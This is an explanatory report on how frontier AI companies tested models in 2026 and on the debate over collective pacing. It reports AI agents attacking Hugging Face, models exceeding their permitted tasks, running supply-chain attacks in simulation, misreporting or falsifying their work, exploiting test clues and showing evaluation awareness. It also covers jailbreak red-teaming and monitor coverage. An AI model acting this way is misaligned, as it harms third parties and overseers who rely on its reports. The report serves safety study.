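# Company testing before release or collective limits on pace: two ways to keep frontier AI safe

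## What do the two sides propose, and where do they disagree?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and each mostly decides for itself when a new model is safe enough to release. In 2026 the people who run these companies began to argue in public about whether this is good enough. Some think it is, provided that each company tests its models thoroughly and withholds any that are unsafe. Others think even a conscientious company cannot keep doing this while its rivals race ahead, and they want limits on the pace of development that bind every leading company.

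Pre-release testing means the checks that a developer runs on a model, or lets outsiders run, before the public or customers can use it. Collective restraint means limits on building or releasing more capable models that bind all leading developers, by agreement or by law. Unilateral restraint means that a company delays or withholds its own model without any promise from rivals. Advocates of collective limits call their aim pacing, which means slowing the gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

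### How a frontier model is made and reaches users

Building a model starts with pretraining. The developer trains a neural network, in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights), to predict text fragment by fragment across an enormous amount of writing and code. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the numbers to make later predictions slightly better. Over a run that can last months, the network learns grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, when a model develops its foundational capabilities.

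A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Tasks may include solving mathematics problems, fixing faulty programs or completing long jobs on a computer. This training turns the model into an agent, which can carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or command line. Developers also do much of their work on alignment at this stage. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend.

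The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses the model in its own work. This may begin well before any release. One obvious use for a capable new model is to help build a more capable successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic announced a rule in November 2026 to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The rule suggests that such use could otherwise start immediately.

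Release is the last stage. Most frontier developers keep the parameters on their own computers and sell access, which lets them add restrictions later or withdraw the model. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies.

ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026) describes a much smaller product in which the later stages are easy to see. Salesforce, a business-software company, took an existing open model from the chipmaker Nvidia and trained it further, partly by reinforcement learning. It then used the resulting model, Koa, in an assistant for its own employees, and planned customer pilots for October and wider availability by winter. Koa is not a frontier model, but frontier models go through the same stages in the same order, with a test just before release coming near the end.

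### Each company answers for its own models

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, set out the company-level position in a post on X on 15 September 2026. Without naming anyone, he distanced himself from the coordinated slowdown that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had proposed three days earlier. According to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace safe training requires, and can ensure this on its own. His example was Meta's Muse, which the company had held back for several months while it worked to make the model safer and more secure. He said Meta had not asked its rivals to go first.

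Zuckerberg gave two reasons why a company would behave this way: users will not want agents that ignore their instructions, and companies are liable for the harm their systems cause (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He also said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to products that serve people rather than to a race towards recursive self-improvement, and that other labs could do the same. This is a kind of limit on pace, but each company would set its own.

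Jensen Huang made a blunter case on the same day. He runs Nvidia, which sells the chips on which most frontier models depend, so he has a commercial interest in how fast their developers go. *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him telling the audience at Salesforce's annual conference that the industry needs no new laws or regulations. He sees safety as an engineering problem and the choice between speed and safety as a "false choice".

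Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidias Huang diverges with CEOs of Anthropic, OpenAI on AI safety* (2026) reports that Huang told companies to run as fast as they can, but to "take a pause" if they feel that the company is out of control or the product will not be safe. The company-level position therefore allows for pauses, but it leaves the decision to the company that has the problem and requires nothing of the others in the meantime. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, who interviewed both Huang and Amodei on that stage, similarly told reporters that companies should speed up or slow down as they see fit and then answer for the result.

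Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, places Zuckerberg closer to Huang than to Amodei, which seems right on the question of a joint slowdown. But their emphasis differs. Huang spoke against new law, while Zuckerberg spoke against the idea that a lab should wait for an industry-wide agreement before doing the right thing.

### All the leading companies slow down together

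The collective position took its current form in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies succeed, capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, so society may need "the option to buy time". But the signatories argue that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the technical and governance tools for slowing down together do not exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

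Asking for the option to slow down is more modest than asking for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the text as a request for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a stop or a pause.

One version of the letter lists 1,171 signatories, and The Decoder counted more than 1,200. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google; and John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed about two months before Zuckerberg's post. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

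In an earlier call to slow down, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in 2023 asking for a pause on giant AI experiments. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to learn much from.

By 12 September 2026, Amodei had changed his mind about the timing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the field had been moving drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second is an incident in July, when a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could have done catastrophic harm. He thinks every frontier company should act as though the incident had happened to it.

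His plan has three steps. In the first, each company has a team of embedded evaluators check whether it keeps its safety commitments. These are outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic immediately committed to this step on its own. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. The third is an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support, as did Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes Altman as saying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."

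In November the debate turned to legislation. On 22 November Pachocki published an essay calling for shared measures of AI progress and of how well people can monitor it, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI issued statements within hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a US law with five elements, including mandatory testing and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence. It also proposes that developers prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold (a level of ability that requires stronger protections).

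Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This was partly public already, although news reports treated it as an announcement. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post hostile to the company, points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had mentioned a delay of more than a month. The post adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date. That complaint is fair and applies equally to Meta's account of Muse, because outsiders mostly have to take a company's word when it describes its own restraint.

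### The camps overlap

It would be easy to read all this as testing against slowing down. Hardly anyone in the debate holds either view in pure form.

Zuckerberg and Amodei agree that a company should not be the only judge of its own work. Zuckerberg, quoted by Mathur, wrote that "engaging independent evaluators and advisors is industry best practice", and he wants more evaluators and a wider variety of them. Amodei wants stronger scrutiny, with evaluators who work on site and examine training processes as well as finished models. His proposed law would make testing compulsory, so he does not regard pacing as a substitute for it.

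He also does not want to halt AI development. The September essay says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and Part 2 calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". However, the Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wants the US government to be able to halt work on a particular model that has become too powerful to contain easily. Some advocates of collective limits think this is too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that developers should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. His reason is that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China.

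Altman is harder to place. He backs collective standards, but at Dreamforce he criticised companies that promise to be responsible only if others are. He said a company should state what it will do "no matter what", which is close to Zuckerberg's position. OpenAI has acted on this at least once. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". In its November statement, however, OpenAI used the same episode to argue for shared standards, because it could not tell whether other labs were working to comparable ones.

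The signatories of the July letter also disagree with one another, as their personal comments beneath it show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a deadly race and must coordinate to slow it if humanity is to survive. Schulman signed mainly to establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary, and would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become sprawling, according to The Decoder. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. The thousand signatures therefore show wide support for developing the tools, but give little indication of how many signatories would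 want to use them now.

### What the dispute turns on

If nearly everyone wants testing, the disagreement is over whether testing by each company is enough, and that depends on several matters of fact.

One point of disagreement is whether tests can be trusted. A developer can withhold an unsafe model only if it knows the model is unsafe, and OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If tests miss the worst faults, a company could follow Huang's advice in good faith and still release a dangerous model.

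Testing before release protects customers, but it doesn't prevent harm that a model causes earlier, whether during training, during the tests themselves or while it works inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, and they ran partly on a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

The two sides contradict each other most directly on competition. Zuckerberg believes that customers and liability push a company towards caution, whereas the July letter describes a pressure not to slow down that no company or country can easily resist alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. By those estimates, a delay of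 several months, like Meta's, could erase a company's whole lead.

The last question is whether a collective limit can work without sacrificing too much. Somebody would have to define the limit, check that companies in more than one country obey it, and judge whether the added safety is worth delaying medical and economic benefits. This question is partly independent of the others, because a person might distrust the tests, expect harm before release, and doubt that any company will hold back alone, yet still agree with Sawyer that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good.

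## How does a company test a model before release?

The large developers follow roughly the same steps. They decide which harms are serious enough to test for, measure whether the model could contribute to them, try to break the safeguards meant to prevent this, and check how the model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. They then compare the results with thresholds they wrote in advance, decide whether and how to release the model, and monitor it afterwards. The steps overlap, and developers repeat many of them whenever training produces a new version.

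The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is one of the fullest public accounts of how a company tests a model before release. A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards. This one is as long as a short book and covers a model that OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026. Its weakness is that OpenAI wrote it about its own product, although the company included a good deal that does not flatter the model.

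### Choosing which harms to test for

A company starts with threat models, accounts of who might cause a catastrophe with the model's help, and how. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. For cyberattacks, its staff considered what would happen if someone used Astra to write a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disrupt industrial control systems, or break into international financial systems at a cost of billions of dollars. They also considered attacks that the model starts without a malicious user. Those could happen inside OpenAI as well as outside, so the company needs precautions well before release.

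For biological weapons, the planners look for the step where an attacker is most likely to get stuck. OpenAI assumes that a novice trying to make a known pathogen would struggle most in the laboratory, because much of the practical skill never gets written down. An expert trying to create a new pathogen would have different problems, such as designing it. This assumption determines what the tests measure, so if novices get stuck somewhere else, a model could do badly on every laboratory question and still be dangerous.

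Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists the risks the company tested for under its safety policy: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment. Companies also test for more ordinary harms, such as bad responses to suicidal users, false statements, and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

### Measuring dangerous capabilities

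To test whether a model could help people make a biological weapon, developers give it safer tasks that need some of the same skills and compare its results with those of human experts. To assess whether Astra could help novices do this, OpenAI gave it four tests and set an "indicative threshold" for each, usually at about the 80th percentile of expert scores.

| Test | Task | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
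|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 laboratory problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Fix 108 errors planted in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 obscure multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is there because a model that refuses dangerous questions can score poorly even when it could answer them. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra refused so often that it falls well short of the threshold on one way of counting and clears it easily on the other. OpenAI took the cautious reading, which put Astra over the threshold on three of the four tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that wrote the virology questions and tested Astra independently, instead leaves refused questions out of the total, but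 neither method shows what the model would have answered.

A better way to avoid this problem is to test a version of the model that does not refuse, which developers call a helpful-only model. This is part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Testers also try different prompts, give the model better tools, and let it work for longer. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of Astra to test whether the model could help an expert design something new. One task was to predict how well certain bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals, using unpublished laboratory results. Astra's best score was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.75. OpenAI based that threshold on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, but calls it preliminary and says such thresholds are difficult to set. It also treats all its results as lower bounds, since someone with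 a better method might get more out of the model.

Cyber tests are easier to score, because an attack either works or doesn't. In ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects the score is inflated, because in one case the model could not exploit the assigned flaw and instead used another published flaw it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws.

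The most demanding cyber test was open-ended. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in. They supervised the work for safety but could not offer hints. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

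OpenAI tested Astra's capacity for self-improvement by asking it to find 41 real bugs that had each taken company researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, which OpenAI says is below its threshold for concern.

Tests become less useful over time. OpenAI retired several because they had become too easy for newer models, and another because its software gave away a clue. In that test, models had to identify which of five candidate proteins worked, without being told how many did. Some versions of Astra inferred that only one worked, because the name of a setting in the test software contained "single_true".

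### Attacking the safeguards

If a model has a dangerous ability, the company also has to test whether its safeguards would stop somebody from using it. OpenAI layers several safeguards. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs separate programs called classifiers that scan conversations and block dangerous replies, and restricts or bans suspicious accounts. In a practice called red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round these safeguards.

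Testing begins with the model alone. In one test, other AI models wrote hostile prompts, half of them from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison slightly favors Astra, because the attackers had tailored the prompts to beat older models. Since a persistent attacker needs to succeed only once, a harder and more realistic test lets the attacker adapt over a long conversation and try repeatedly, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt.

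Testers then attack the whole system. One measured part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on data-centre chips. That estimate covers running Astra but not the attackers. OpenAI's testers could read the company's private safeguard rules and Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. They found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four private firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's standard for a serious one, which must make the model give forbidden help without losing much of its ability.

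Stronger safeguards also block more legitimate work. In SecureBio's tests, a protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The company has to decide how to balance the two, because testing can't determine the right balance.

### Testing alignment

The company runs misuse tests to find out what harm a person could do with the model. It also runs alignment tests to see whether the model misbehaves without being encouraged to, usually by giving it a job that is easiest to finish by misbehaving.

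After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of this kind. It gave Astra some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark, where a model succeeds by finding a hidden piece of text. OpenAI also planted a second piece of text in a neighbouring system that the model had no permission to attack. This gives a model that keeps failing at the real problem an incentive to take the planted text instead. Sol attacked the neighbouring system in 55% of runs at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did.

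OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation fixed, let Astra produce the next turn, and used another model to simulate the computer's responses. A monitor looked for bad behaviour, such as deleting data without permission. These situations are more natural than a planted trap, but most are less likely to elicit bad behaviour. Both kinds of test may mislead if the model suspects that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

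Companies run some alignment tests well before release. OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass them before its own staff can use it widely. Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review of its Claude Mythos Preview model in February 2026 before letting employees use it.

### What outside testers get to see

Developers also let outsiders test their models. The best known are the UK government's AI Security Institute; its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; and METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. Since 2024, the US center has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that give it access to new models before release. Outsiders bring tests the developer may not have thought of, and they have less reason to hope the model passes.

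Outside testers' access varies a lot. SecureBio had a helpful-only version of Astra, with OpenAI's classifiers switched off for the capability tests. Irregular, a security company, ran its own hacking tests in a closed environment. The private red-teaming firms had grey-box access, meaning they could see which safeguard had blocked an attack but not everything behind it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days to test Astra and could read its chain of thought for two of them. It could not read Sol's, so it made some of its comparisons with the older GPT-5.5. Apollo found little misbehaviour but said this was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly because it had so little time. The UK institute also reported limited time. It could not finish testing how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent, and up to 80%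 of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on some long cyber tasks.

OpenAI published only a summary of its report on Astra's safeguards, saying the full details could help attackers. That concern is reasonable, but it means the public can't check the document on which OpenAI's leaders based their decision. Outside testers can warn a company about a model but have no power to stop its release.

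### What the thresholds trigger

Test results matter only if someone has decided how to respond to them. The leading companies have published frameworks for deciding this, each organised around capability thresholds.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability: High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could open unprecedented new ones. For biology, High means giving meaningful help to novices who want to make a known threat, while Critical means helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or doing all the work without people. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

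The required safeguards depend on the risk. An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found that a model that reaches High in biology or cyber requires both security controls and protections against misuse, while one that reaches High in self-improvement requires only security controls. It also noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In general, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company decides what is sufficient.

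Version 3 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in February 2026. It has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could be far more destructive, and calls for stronger protection. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that version 3.3 made CB-2 harder to reach. A model used to qualify if it could significantly help threat actors, but now it must be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this change a clarification in its system card but a revision in the policy itself. The criticism seems fair, because a threshold offers less protection if the company can move it as its models approach it. Version 3 also dropped Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards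 fell short.

Both companies save effort on weaker models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. OpenAI skipped the Critical biology tests for its small model, GPT-6 Luna, because it had scored below an older model on all the High biology tests. This is sensible, but any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

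Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for risks including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Early-warning tests should show when a model is getting close to one. Before releasing a model that has reached a level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe it had identified. If a model gave significant help without going that far, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk.

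### Who decides, and how OpenAI decided on Astra

At each company, insiders make the final decision on whether to release a model. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection, but the company's leadership decides. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind leaves approval to a corporate governance body, and Meta leaves it to senior executives. They may all be conscientious, but they are also accountable for how their company fares against its competitors.

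Astra was the first model to test OpenAI's process at its highest level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, linked the finding and the Hugging Face attack to a wider effort to strengthen safeguards throughout training. The company had already paused some training for two weeks after the attack. A large training run for future versions of Astra stayed on hold until 28 August.

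OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

Whether Astra met either condition was a matter of judgement. OpenAI's experts had watched it break into one browser and one operating system, which doesn't by itself show that it could break into "many" systems. Irregular's results were mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used those results to argue for the lower level, but it chose the higher one, which required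 it to do more work. This is good evidence for Zuckerberg's view that a company can act responsibly without waiting for its rivals.

The decision to release is harder to assess. In the same post on 1 September, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, although it was still running a new round of red-teaming. The release began on 3 September, only 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI published the system card that same day, so the public could not examine the full results beforehand.

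OpenAI also released Astra even though it is harder to monitor than Sol, a drawback that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists among its seven main points. The company argued that Astra is better aligned, so monitors should have less misbehaviour to catch. But part of the evidence for better alignment came from the replayed coding tasks, in which a monitor judged Astra by reading its chain of thought. If that reasoning has become less informative, fewer warnings are weaker evidence of better behaviour. The planted-target test does not have this weakness, because an attack on the neighbouring system is visible in the model's actions.

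OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, with different levels of access for different users. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for trusted users, got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers would follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use the strongest cyber abilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack under standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted security workers.

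Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cyber tasks. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview more tightly, offering it only to partners for defensive security work. A company can therefore restrict a model's release instead of releasing it fully or withholding it, and this often makes more sense for cyber abilities, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

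### Monitoring after release

Testing continues once customers have the model. OpenAI runs a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions during a task for signs that the model has gone beyond what the user wanted. If the monitor detects something serious, it can pause or end the task. In some products, the user can then review what happened and decide whether to resume.

The monitor runs while Astra works and does not approve each step in advance, so Astra may do harm before the monitor intervenes. Coverage also depends on how a customer connects. OpenAI does not apply the monitor to one of its older interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On some requests through the newer interface, the monitor can send an alert but cannot link the requests or pause the work automatically.

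OpenAI also watches for people who spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests, and can restrict or ban their accounts. Outside red-teamers keep looking for jailbreaks. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the model's system card to stress that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable outside them.

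## What has testing before release caught?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI had begun releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks earlier. This is the clearest public case of testing working as Zuckerberg and Huang expect. In the other well-documented cases, the company released the model in some form, with restrictions, late repairs or a published warning.

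### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond the task it was permitted to do without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect.

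These two faults are worse together. A user who gives an agent a long job can't watch every step, and relies on the agent to stay within limits and report honestly at the end. If it oversteps and then misdescribes its work, the user may never find out.

The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* quotes Jain as saying that it was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard. The improvement and the faults may be connected, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to get around an obstacle it should have respected.

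According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI will keep the base model and train it further for later versions, so it gave up only this launch. The decision still came at a bad time for OpenAI, just before its annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic released a competing model. But OpenAI also had unusual reasons to be careful that week. Its agents had recently got into government websites, Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from releasing models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI. People outside the company therefore can't tell how much the tests influenced the decision.

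Only OpenAI vouches for the finding. The Wall Street Journal broke the story with Jain's comments, and the other news reports repeat them without giving any failure rates. The missing numbers became more important in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's admission that this model and a smaller one did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That sounds like a milder, perhaps much milder, form of one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1's release. Without failure rates for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or OpenAI lowered the standard.

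In the same system card, OpenAI reports that both new models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, so it made them refuse more high-risk requests before releasing them. Most faults that testing catches are probably like this one, which the developer reduces before launch and mentions in a sentence.

### A government warning about GPT-6 Astra

The best-documented finding concerns GPT-6 Astra, and it didn't stop the model's release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model would attack people and organisations unrelated to its task, as real agents had recently done during security tests. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulation, which gave the model the same opportunity.

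AISI used an AI model to write 100 scenarios. In a typical one, Astra joins a hacking exercise after many failed attempts. Its instructions list the networks it may attack, but internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Another model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, invents the result of every command, so nothing Astra does can reach a real system. AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, and switched off Astra's misuse filters to see what it would do without them.

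AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on. Astra reached the last stage, an attempt to get harmful code into a public software project, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of scenarios, never did. These figures, from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), are probably too low, because some runs ended while the model was still trying.

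Unclear instructions explain most of the problem but not all of it. The instructions listed what was in bounds without saying that everything else was out. AISI tested the effect of this on the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early trials. When the researchers added a sentence ruling out anything not on the list, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, which neither older model ever did. It always got the same automated reply, to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it took this as a yes.

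A stronger objection is that Astra may have attacked because it realised the targets were fake. It often discussed this possibility, and AISI accepts that it may explain some of the attacks. However, Souly and colleagues found that Astra also attacked targets it had earlier called probably real, and that some of its reasons for thinking targets were fake were wrong. In one case, it judged a 64-character code to be fake because it had counted only 63 characters.

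AISI's first results, which OpenAI published in the system card on 3 September, support the same conclusion. They came from an earlier, less realistic version of the simulation, in which Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%). The rate more than doubled in the more realistic version. It should have fallen if Astra attacked mainly because it realized it was in a simulation. The two versions may differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

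AISI's finding conflicts with most of the other evidence on Astra, which suggests that it behaves better than the older Sol. In OpenAI's own test, Astra left the planted target alone, while Sol often attacked it. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags against Astra and 73 against Sol. Apollo Research caught Astra falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, and Sol in 36 of 100.

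A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, suggests that OpenAI patched known failures without fixing their causes. That would explain why Astra improved enormously on tests that resemble the Hugging Face attack and much less elsewhere. The post overstates its case when it claims that minor flags in the coding tasks were almost equally common for the two models, because they fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%. OpenAI also says that it did not build training exercises to match the planted-target test, though it does penalise cheating in training generally. Still, AISI's test also drew on recent incidents, and Astra did much worse than Sol on it. That result would fit patches that don't carry over to new situations better than it would fit a general improvement in alignment.

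OpenAI released Astra on the day it published AISI's first findings. The release may have been reasonable, because customers get the model with the filters that AISI had switched off, and AISI thinks they would have blocked much of the behaviour. But the finding did not delay the launch, and the public learned the higher rate only on 28 September, 25 days later. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for exceeding its authority, a fault that the model already on sale had also shown in AISI's simulation.

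### Claude Mythos Preview and the cyber ranges

In April 2026, AISI tested the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview rather than its conduct. AISI puts models into cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where they must carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported a significant improvement on these simulations. It later described GPT-5.5 as the second model to finish one, which implies that Mythos Preview was the first.

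The success rates are less certain because Tech Jack Solutions, the technology site that reports them, could not check them against AISI's own page. It reports that Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in April and six of ten in a later test. It also reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts on a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before.

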